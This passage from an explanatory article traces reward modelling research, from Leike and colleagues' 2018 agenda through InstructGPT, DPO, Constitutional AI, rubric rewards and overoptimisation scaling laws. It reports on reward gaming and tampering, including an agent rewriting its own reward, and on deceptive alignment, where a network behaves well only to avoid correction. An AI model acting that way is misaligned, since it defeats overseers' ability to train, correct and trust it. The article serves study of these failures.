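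The distribution of the feedback matters as well. People mostly judge behaviour the agent has already shown, but the reward model must also score behaviour the agent has never tried, so that it can encourage promising behaviour and discourage harmful behaviour. Modern neural networks typically extrapolate linearly far from their training data. Suppose a reward model trained on robots walking at 1 to 3 metres per second has learned to give one point for each metre per second. It might predict a reward of 100 for a robot moving at 100 metres per second, although that robot would be out of control. The policy can also fail in unfamiliar situations, but developers can sometimes retrain it if the reward model still works.

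Reward hacking means getting more reward than intended. It includes reward gaming, in which an agent exploits an error in the reward function, as the CoastRunners boat did, and reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. An agent might tamper with the feedback, the observations that reach the reward model, the reward model's code or the part of the computer that holds the reward. Super Mario World lets players run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score.

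A better reward model can prevent gaming, but preventing tampering may require more secure software and hardware. Leike and colleagues considered the known examples of tampering somewhat contrived. They were more worried about gaming, which they called "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

Some outcomes are unacceptable even if they happen only once. Developers can restart a simulation after a disaster, but they can't undo the harm when a cooking robot uses a poisonous ingredient. The robot has to learn to avoid such actions without trying them, and to keep avoiding them when conditions change or somebody deliberately feeds it misleading inputs.

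An agent can behave badly even if its reward model is correct. Leike and colleagues defined the reward-result gap as the difference between the reward model and the reward that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's policy, which is the reward the agent seems to be optimising. The gap can arise because training stops too early, rewards are too rare to learn from, or the agent never explores the best behaviour. They suggested that developers might have to adapt the reward to the agent's weaknesses, for example by using it to keep a clumsy robot well away from a staircase, even though the user minds only if the robot falls.

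### Ten possible remedies

Leike and colleagues presented the following approaches as directions to explore, and matched each of them to the obstacles it might reduce.

| Approach | How it works | Obstacles it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Online feedback | People judge the current policy's behaviour throughout training | Amount of feedback; feedback distribution; reward hacking |
| Off-policy feedback | People judge behaviour that the agent has not tried | Reward hacking; unacceptable outcomes |
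| Existing data | The system learns about human intentions from films and text | Amount of feedback |
| Hierarchical feedback | People judge details and the overall result separately | Amount of feedback |
| Natural language | People give goals and feedback in words | Amount of feedback; feedback distribution |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | The agent predicts and scores the results of a plan before acting | Reward hacking; unacceptable outcomes |
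| Side-constraints | A learned model blocks certain actions | Reward hacking; unacceptable outcomes |
| Adversarial training | Agents search for failures, which people then review | Reward hacking; unacceptable outcomes; reward-result gap |
| Uncertainty estimates | The reward model indicates how reliable its predictions are | Amount of feedback; feedback distribution; reward-result gap |
| Inductive bias | Developers choose networks that tend to generalise in the right way | Amount of feedback; feedback distribution; reward-result gap |

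Off-policy feedback resembles the way people learn about dangers from stories. Before a kitchen robot has handled bleach, a user could warn it never to put bleach near food. Leike and colleagues also considered showing people generated videos of hypothetical events, but thought the videos might omit important details or be impossible to understand. Descriptions in words seemed more feasible to them.

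Existing data can be expensive to prepare. The films longer than 40 minutes on the Internet Movie Database run to about 500,000 hours in total. The researchers estimated that annotating them would cost about $50 million, assuming each hour of film takes ten hours of work at $10 an hour. They illustrated hierarchical feedback with a novel, for which one set of judgements could cover spelling and tone and another the plot, which nobody can judge from a single paragraph.

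Model-based reinforcement learning can remove an incentive to tamper. Suppose a cleaning robot could rewrite its reward model so that every result earns 1,000 points. If the robot maximised the reward it expected to receive, it would choose this plan. A model-based agent can instead predict the state of the floor and score it with the current reward model. The floor would still be dirty, so the plan gets a low score. This requires the reward model to score predicted outcomes accurately, and it does not help if the current model already overrates some kinds of dirty floor.

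Side-constraints can work better than penalties because an agent can earn enough reward to make up for a penalty. If an agent loses 100 points for breaking a vase but gains 150 from a loophole behind it, the highest-scoring policy is to break the vase. A side-constraint blocks that action, but people then have to know which actions could lead to disaster.

The remedies can also make other obstacles worse. Adversarial training produces failures that people must review, which could make the feedback too expensive. Uncertainty estimates would let an agent ask for help or act cautiously in unfamiliar situations, but Leike and colleagues wrote that deep learning could not yet detect such situations reliably enough.

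### Five ways to establish trust

Developers also need evidence that the finished agent is aligned. Leike and colleagues hoped to eventually convince outsiders with safety certificates, such as a score on a secret test or a proof that a computer can check.

Some of the evidence can come from design choices. Because the reward model is separate from the policy, developers can examine it directly. In Atari experiments by Borja Ibarz and others, the learned reward matched the game score well in BeamRider, Hero and Qbert, but poorly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. Designers could also split the policy into one part that writes a plan, such as a recipe or research proposal, and another that carries it out after a person approves it.

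Testing can use feedback that the reward model did not see in training, simulations designed to expose particular problems, or attackers who try to make the agent misbehave. Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms people understand, how a network reaches its decisions.

Formal verification would give mathematical proof that a network has a specified property, and by 2018 researchers had verified networks with more than a million parameters. But somebody has to specify the property, and if a learned model does so, the proof is only as useful as that model is accurate. The most ambitious option is a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees, for example about how much data it needs to reach a given accuracy. Leike and colleagues wrote that popular deep learning methods had a dire lack of such guarantees.

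### When a correct reward produces the wrong goal

Leike and colleagues argued that anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for. Later work cast doubt on this, because training favours policies that earn high reward in the training environment, and policies with quite different goals can earn the same reward there.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door in mazes where all the doors are red. A reward of 1 for reaching anything red would fit this training equally well. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent might still navigate well but head for the red objects instead of the doors.

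In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with mesa-optimisers, their term for networks that search through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective of their own. They distinguished outer alignment, which is matching the training objective to people's intentions, from inner alignment, which is matching the network's objective to the training objective. In the most serious case, deceptive alignment, a network with a different objective would behave well because it could predict that bad behaviour would lead to correction, and it could change its behaviour once that threat had gone. They called their work speculative and wrote that systems at the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers.

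Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported the first experiments on this kind of failure. David Krueger co-wrote both this paper and the 2018 agenda. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a game where the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

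The agent sometimes collected the coin anyway because it was in its path. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), reports success rates of 59.13 percent for a standard agent and 55.50 percent for a baseline. The small difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The training reward was correct, but it did not settle whether colour or shape mattered. They trained another agent to open chests in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with more keys than chests, it routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. The researchers suggested that agents learn such substitute goals because they are simpler than the intended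 goal or provide more frequent reward.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave a definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. A model's goal has misgeneralised if the model can do the intended task in a new situation but its behaviour fits a different goal. One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a partner that always went in the wrong order, the agent kept following it despite observing the penalties this brought, and did far worse than a random policy. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it only got stuck.

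Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, made a milder mistake of the same kind. Shah and colleagues showed it ten examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?"

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of its environment and a biased reward model. A more accurate model of the environment would improve the agent's planning, but it could also make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

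The 2018 agenda partly anticipated this problem. Hubinger and colleagues described inner misalignment as a kind of reward-result gap, and the CoinRun result fits the definition, since the agent behaved as if it were rewarded for reaching the end of the level. However, most of the causes Leike and colleagues gave for this gap were failures to learn well, such as poor exploration, and they mentioned changes in the environment only briefly. The CoinRun agent had learned to play well, and nobody could have detected its goal from its behaviour in the training levels, where the coin was at the end of the level.

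The agenda's proposed remedies for the gap do apply here. Adversarial training could find situations in which two possible goals conflict, uncertainty estimates could identify unfamiliar situations, and inductive bias affects which goal a network learns. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the results. But developers have to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues imagined a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for a user who liked meeting friends there. It might keep booking restaurants after she began to prefer video calls, and its developers would probably not have included a pandemic in its training.

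These game experiments used programmed rewards, so they tested only the policy. A reward model could make the same mistake if every clip that people preferred showed the agent reaching a coin at the end of the level. A possible example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues speculated that it had learned to be informative even when the information was harmful. But the people who judged its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers.

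*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. On this view, an agent might learn to pursue the reward signal itself, which in training it could obtain only by doing the task. The paper offers an argument and no new experiment, and its example of a correct reward producing the wrong goal is again the coin at the end of the level. Shah and colleagues noted that, because they had designed many of their examples to show the failure, the examples provide little information about how often trained systems acquire unintended goals.

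### One agent and one user

Leike and colleagues intended the agenda to identify the research that would show whether reward modelling could be a scalable solution to alignment. They wrote that success was not guaranteed and cautioned against reading the agenda as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

The 2018 agenda was also limited to aligning one agent with one user. It set aside the "preference payload", which includes whose preferences an agent should follow, how to combine different users' preferences, and when an agent should disobey. In the conference slides *Scalable agent alignment*, Leike (2019) listed these questions separately from the alignment problem.

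Leike and colleagues claimed that their approach would work with any ethical, social or legal framework if people could supply enough feedback. Somebody still has to choose who gives the feedback and decide how to handle disagreements, like those that may have arisen among the contractors in 2017.

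## Language assistants trained on human preferences

The tasks Leike and colleagues had in mind in 2018, such as answering emails and writing software, consist largely of reading and writing text. Language models made it possible to try reward modelling on these tasks. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). This first stage of training, called pretraining, produces a system that continues documents, which is not always what a user wants. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, showed OpenAI's model GPT-3 a short program and asked what a list in the program was for. In one sample, GPT-3 continued with four multiple-choice options, as an exam paper might, and did not pick one.

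### First attempts with style and summaries

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue passages from books in either a happy or a vividly descriptive style. Paid labellers read each passage with four continuations and picked the best. Labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original on 88 percent of passages for the happy style and 86 percent for the descriptive one. On 77 percent of passages, they also preferred the happy model to one trained to score highly with a program that recognised positive product reviews.

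For summarization, the researchers collected 60,000 labeller choices between summaries for each of two collections, Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of the posts and 84 percent of the articles, but the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for posts and 98 percent for news. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of the source text to the model's summaries.

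The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some labellers mainly checked for copying because it was quick. They concluded that the labellers had judged something other than the quality the researchers wanted.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore supervised the labelling much more closely. They gave labellers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. Labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77 percent of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73 percent.

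"Learning to summarize from human feedback" used 64,832 human comparisons between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts to train models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to those of the original posters 61 percent of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43 percent of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model won about 65 percent of comparisons even after the researchers corrected for the greater length of its summaries. But the labelling took thousands of hours, compared with about five for an Atari game in 2017.

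### The three stages

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to almost any written request. Most of their prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models, and they included requests for stories, answers, ideas and rewritten text. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. Training had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them by supervised learning. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
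2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the model from the first stage to write answers that the reward model scored highly. This stage used about 31,000 prompts and no further human labels.

Ranking produces more comparisons each time a person reads a prompt, since four ranked answers contain 6 pairs and nine contain 36. The reward model was a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced, so that it produced a single score instead of predicting the next token. It had 6 billion parameters and was trained with the same loss function as the reward models of 2017.

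OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. Labellers preferred answers from the largest, with 175 billion parameters, to those from GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent when GPT-3 was given examples of how to respond. They even preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

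The reinforcement learning stage for the largest model took less than 2 percent as much computation as pretraining. It made the model worse at some standard tests of reading and translation, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. They recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into this stage.

InstructGPT also made mistakes that reflected its feedback. When the researchers asked why it was important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. It also often hedged on simple questions, which the researchers suspected was because they had told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty.

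### The penalty for drifting

All three projects subtracted a penalty from the reward when the policy moved away from the model it started from. If r is the reward model's score for an answer, π is the probability that the current policy gives it and π₀ is its probability under the starting model, the policy trains on

R = r − β log(π / π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that an answer scores 2.0, β is 0.1 and the logarithm is 5, which means the policy has become about 148 times as likely to give this answer. The reward is then 2.0 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. Another answer might score only 1.8 but have a logarithm of 1. Its reward is 1.7, so training favours it over the first.

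Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to stop the policy from settling on one kind of answer, and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on, which limits overoptimisation. Ziegler and colleagues also made it part of the task definition, asking labellers to judge only style and relying on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The best possible policy under this reward multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two answers are equally likely at first and their scores differ by 0.5, a β of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring one 148 times as likely as the other, while a β of 1 makes it only 1.6 times as likely.

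### What changed from 2017

In the Atari experiments, people compared clips of a second or two, and the reward model scored every step. For language models, labellers compare whole answers, and the reward model gives each answer one score, at the end. Comparing whole answers lets people judge qualities that a fragment would not show, such as whether an answer contradicts itself, but it requires much more reading.

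Researchers also began to collect feedback in batches. Ziegler and colleagues had at first collected it online, while the policy was training. The resulting summaries beat those of a model trained only on labels for the original policy's outputs on about 65 percent of texts. But a fault in any part of the system stopped the whole run, and by the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. They recommended collecting a large batch, training on it and then collecting another, which Stiennon and colleagues did.

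Collecting comparisons in batches brings back some of the risk that led to the endless rallies in Pong. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT involved answers from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The drift penalty partly makes up for this by keeping the policy's answers close to the kind people have judged.

The third change is that both networks start from a pretrained language model. The 2017 reward model had to learn from comparisons what a ball or a car looked like. A pretrained language model already represents much of what people mean by "happy" or "accurate", so it mainly has to learn from the comparisons which of these qualities to reward.

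Leike and colleagues hoped that more capable agents would need less feedback for this reason. The style experiments support this, since models trained on 5,000 and 20,000 choices did about equally well. Stiennon and colleagues also found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percent, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8 percent. On those averages, doubling the model's size improves accuracy about as much as tripling the data.

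InstructGPT could also follow some instructions in French and answer questions about code, although its feedback contained very little of either. The total amount of feedback still grew after 2017, because researchers moved on to harder and more varied tasks. A better-informed model also doesn't correct a mistaken standard in its feedback, as researchers found when 60,000 human choices rewarded copying.

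### Training without a separate reward model

Reinforcement learning on a large language model is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train the policy on comparisons directly. Their derivation starts from the best policy described above:

1. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best policy is π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). Z(x) is the sum that rescales the probabilities, and nobody can compute it in practice because there are too many possible answers.
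2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
3. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels.

What remains is a loss that depends only on the policy and the starting model:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β log(π(b)/π₀(b)))

Here a is the answer the person preferred, b is the one they rejected, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)). At the start of training, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted probability of the person's choice is 0.5. If β is 0.1 and training raises the first logarithm to 5 and lowers the second to −5, the implied rewards become 0.5 and −0.5, the predicted probability rises to 0.731, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31.

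Rafailov and colleagues tested direct preference optimisation (DPO) on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Judged by OpenAI's GPT-4, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for summaries produced with the usual reinforcement learning. Human judges preferred DPO to reinforcement learning in 58 percent of direct comparisons.

DPO gives up the separate reward model that Leike and colleagues had valued, which developers could examine independently of the policy. Developers can still compute an implied reward for any answer from its probabilities under the trained and reference models. But this reward only measures how much more likely training has made the answer, and the policy is by definition the best one for its own implied reward. When a DPO model misbehaves, developers cannot check whether it learned the wrong reward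 or failed to follow the right one, because the reward model and the policy are the same network.

A separate reward model can also score new answers to prompts that no person has labelled, as it did in the third stage of InstructGPT. The original form of DPO learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises to unfamiliar prompts, though it did better than reinforcement learning in a first test on news articles. They also left open what form overoptimisation takes without an explicit reward.

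### Feedback from AI models guided by written principles

The comparisons can also come from a language model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at the AI company Anthropic without human labels for harmfulness. They wrote a separate set of 16 principles for each of the two training stages and called the principles a constitution.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. When asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then had the model criticise its answer according to a randomly drawn principle and rewrite it. They did this four times for each prompt, then used supervised learning to fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and in large models the rewriting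 worked almost as well without them.

The second stage followed the usual method, except that a model made the comparisons. It received a prompt, two answers and a principle, such as choosing the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. If it gave the first answer a probability of 0.8, the reward model's training target was 0.8. The reward model learned from 182,831 of these AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

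Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities, and it almost never evaded a question. The comparison was not quite even, because the human labels came from a period when labellers tended to reward evasive replies, while the crowdworkers in the final tests were told to prefer replies that gave reasons for objecting. With too much training, the new assistant also became preachy and added stock phrases telling users they were valued and cared for.

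Bai and colleagues saw an advantage in training on written principles, because people can read them, whereas nobody can summarise the goals implied by tens of thousands of human labels. But the result also depends on how the model that makes the comparisons interprets the principles.

### When annotators want different things

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, even though OpenAI had selected them partly for their agreement with its researchers. Some of the disagreement probably came from carelessness, but people also want different things from an answer. As in 2017, the loss function treats both as random error.

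Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators always prefer a short answer to a certain question and 40 always prefer a long one. The reward model fits these choices best when it scores the short answer higher by log(60/40), or about 0.41. If both answers are equally likely at first and β is 0.1, the best policy gives the short answer 98 percent of the time, and a policy that only maximised the score would always give it.

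A reward model would learn the same scores whether 60 of 100 people always chose the short answer and 40 never did, or all 100 were nearly indifferent and each chose it 60 percent of the time. A policy trained on those scores would consistently fail 40 people in the first case and hardly disappoint anyone in the second. Developers can distinguish the two cases only if they record who made each comparison and ask several people about the same answers. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT were each labelled by only one contractor.

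Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models had learned only the preferences of particular people. They trained the models on four groups of labellers and predicted the choices of a fifth. Accuracy on the fifth group was 69.6 percent, only slightly below the 72.4 percent for labellers in the training groups. This suggests the labellers had much in common. But most were English speakers from the United States or Southeast Asia, and the test could not measure how well the models would predict other people's choices.

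One proposal is to give more weight to the people an answer affects most. Ouyang and colleagues suggested this for text about minority groups, and Stiennon and colleagues had earlier proposed hiring labellers from the affected groups. Another proposal is to train a model that adapts to the preferences of different groups. In the example above, it could give short answers to the 60 and long ones to the 40. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that such models could still affect the wider public, and that somebody would have to decide which groups to represent. They thought it impossible to align one system with everyone's preferences at once.

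Written principles make the disagreement explicit, so people can argue about the wording. Bai and colleagues admitted that they had chosen their principles ad hoc and thought a larger group should revise them. Their reward model also learned a compromise, but between 16 principles rather than many people.

### Automatic checks and written rubrics

By 2025, developers were training models on mathematics and code with rewards that need no human judge. A program compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs its code, and rewards the model if the result is correct. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* credits it with substantial improvements in mathematical reasoning and programming.

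Like the score in CoastRunners, these rewards are written rules, and somebody still has to decide what they should cover. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that developers may also want to reward style, consistency or the length of an answer, and cites 2026 work from Microsoft and Xiaomi. A program also cannot check most of what people ask for. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), verifiable rewards fail for the vast majority of real-world tasks.

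For those tasks, many researchers now use rubrics, which split the quality of an answer into separate criteria for a language model to mark. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) applies them to agents that search for evidence and write research reports. A model marks each criterion from 0 to 4. The rubric score is the average of these marks, each divided by 4 and weighted by the criterion's importance. For three criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1 and marks of 4, 2 and 0, the score is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 6 = 0.67. This score makes up half of the total reward. The rest depends on the report's format, its citations and the agent's use of its search tool.

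A rubric makes the goal easier to inspect than a single learned score does, but the reward is only as good as the grading model.

### Reward models that write out their reasoning

Developers have therefore tried to build better reward models. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University. For each request, the 27-billion-parameter model writes its own principles, criticises the answers against them and then scores each answer from 1 to 10.

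Human comparisons are still useful here as training data for the reward model, which itself learns by reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues note that any collection of preferences can supply the signal. The model receives a reward of 1 if it gives its highest score to the answer marked as best in the data, and −1 otherwise.

Because the model writes a different critique each time, developers can run it repeatedly and add up the scores. Suppose it gives two answers 7 and 6 on the first run, 5 and 8 on the second, and 6 and 7 on the third. The totals are 18 and 21, so the second answer ranks higher. An ordinary reward model produces the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing.

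Across four tests of picking the better answer, the model's accuracy averaged 69.9 percent with one critique and 71.0 percent with 32. It rose to 72.8 percent when a second model discarded the critiques that looked least reliable. An ordinary reward model built from the same language model averaged 68.6 percent, but it did better on questions with a checkable answer, scoring 66.7 percent against 59.8 percent with a single critique. Liu and colleagues measured only how well the model judged answers, and left training a policy with it to future work.

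Some judges learn without new human comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading language models score each answer against a rubric, and the reward model trains to match the median score. *Open Rubric System* (2026) relies more on written criteria, using a general rubric to govern how the judge reasons about each pair of answers.

A written critique may not restore the inspectable reward that DPO gave up, because these training methods reward the verdict without checking the explanation. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* deliberately leaves the free-form reasoning unsupervised, and Liu and colleagues reward their model only for its scores. A judge trained this way can reach the right verdict for reasons other than those it writes down.

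## When the agent exploits the learned reward or the person judging

A reward model can fail by mispredicting people's judgements in situations that nobody has judged, or by accurately predicting judgements that are mistaken. In both cases, reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour the error rewards. Atari games are convenient for studying prediction errors because the game score shows how well the agent is actually playing.

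### Adding demonstrations to comparisons

The Atari agents of 2017 began with random play, which rarely produces anything worth comparing. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained their agents to imitate an expert game tester, who recorded three to nine runs of each of nine games. The agents then trained on a reward model learned from comparisons of short clips, as in 2017. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons using the game score. The longest schedule had 6,800 comparisons.

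With about 1,000 comparisons, this combination of demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The agents outplayed the expert in Pong and Enduro, which even perfect imitation could not have achieved. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, and they helped most in games where an agent seldom scores by chance. Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Qbert, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without them. Demonstrations worsened performance in Enduro, where the expert played relatively poorly.

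Private Eye was the exception, because adding comparisons to imitation made the agent much worse unless the program also generated extra comparisons in which the expert's clip always beat the agent's.

When human contractors replaced the program, the agents did better only in BeamRider. They did about as well in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

### Which reward models matched the score

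To find out why, Ibarz and colleagues compared the learned reward with the game score over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. The reward models trained on the program's comparisons generally matched the score well, especially over the longer stretches. Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye were harder to learn because points are so rare that most pairs of clips contain none. Differences in reward size were also hard to learn, because a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100.

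Reward models trained on human comparisons matched the game score well over long stretches in Enduro, Qbert and Hero, but failed to match it in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors made mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of their comparisons, but random errors at that rate do serious damage only in Montezuma's Revenge.

The other cause was that the contractors tried to teach good habits. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked the agent down for dying, which the game does not penalise, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball, because play restarted with an easy hit. These reward models had learned roughly what the contractors rewarded, so the problem was in the contractors' feedback.

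### Training on a frozen reward model

In a further test, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run of each game, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. This did not significantly improve the results in any game, even though the finished model gave useful rewards from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse than agents whose reward model was still being updated during training. It found loopholes in the learned reward, and its predicted reward rose sharply while its game score collapsed.

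The collapse in Hero is surprising because Hero's reward model had matched the score well. But the researchers had measured that match on the play of an agent trained together with the reward model, and the new agent could behave differently. The match was also looser over short stretches of play, which Ibarz and colleagues thought made a reward model exploitable in games where an agent can benefit from badly timed rewards. For example, if a model gives some of the reward for a treasure just before the agent picks it up, the agent could approach the treasure repeatedly without taking it.

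Scores sometimes fell temporarily with online feedback too, especially when many comparisons were wrong. But the researchers found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the reward model, which is consistent with the endless rallies in the 2017 Pong test.

### Measuring overoptimisation in language models

A language assistant has no game score to show when training has gone too far, and asking people to rate its answers at many points during training takes a very large number of judgements. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3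 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models.

They used two methods of optimisation, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, a policy writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This changes which answers come out but leaves the policy's network unchanged.

To measure how far the answers had moved from those of the starting policy, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of log(π/π₀), the same quantity that appears in the drift penalty. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 when n is 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

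best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R starts at zero, α governs how quickly quality improves at first, and β governs how strongly further optimisation works against it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.1 in the best-of-n formula, so quality is d(1 − 0.1d). Quality reaches 0.9 at d = 1 and 2.1 at d = 3, and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. It then falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and to zero at d = 10, where the answers are no better than before any optimisation. The score from the smaller reward model keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would think the answers were still improving.

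These round numbers are only an illustration. To reach d = 5 by best-of-n, a policy would have to write about 200 billion answers to each prompt. The largest test used 60,000 answers, which gives a d of about 3.2. Gao and colleagues had chosen the formula when they had data only up to 1,000 answers, so the larger test checked the formula's predictions, which held up.

For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at exp(α/β). With α at 1 and β at 0.5, the peak is at 2.7 and the zero at 7.4. The decline is more gradual than in best-of-n, where quality returns to zero at twice the distance of the peak, but the distances are not comparable because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy for the same improvement. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the smaller model's score rather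 than against distance.

Larger reward models had a smaller β and so withstood more optimisation. More data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters did not seem to exploit errors faster than one with 1.2 billion. It reached its peak at almost the same distance, and the gap between the two scores was almost the same. Only two sizes were tested, so this may not hold for much larger policies.

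DPO and similar methods train a policy directly on comparisons, so they have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) nevertheless found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, measuring quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) added the amount of preference data to the law. Their version fit the data with an R² of 97 to 99 percent, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion.

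### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in a reward model explains why true quality rises less than the score, but not why it would fall. Suppose the score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error are normally distributed with equal spread. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points better than average, and the other 2 points are error. True quality would therefore keep rising with the score, on average half as fast.

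Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. In their example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that extra length always helps. Optimisation then keeps lengthening answers after extra length has stopped helping. The researchers had seen this in other experiments, where policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

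In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not think their models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they warned that their curves might break down for systems that could.

### When the judge is fooled

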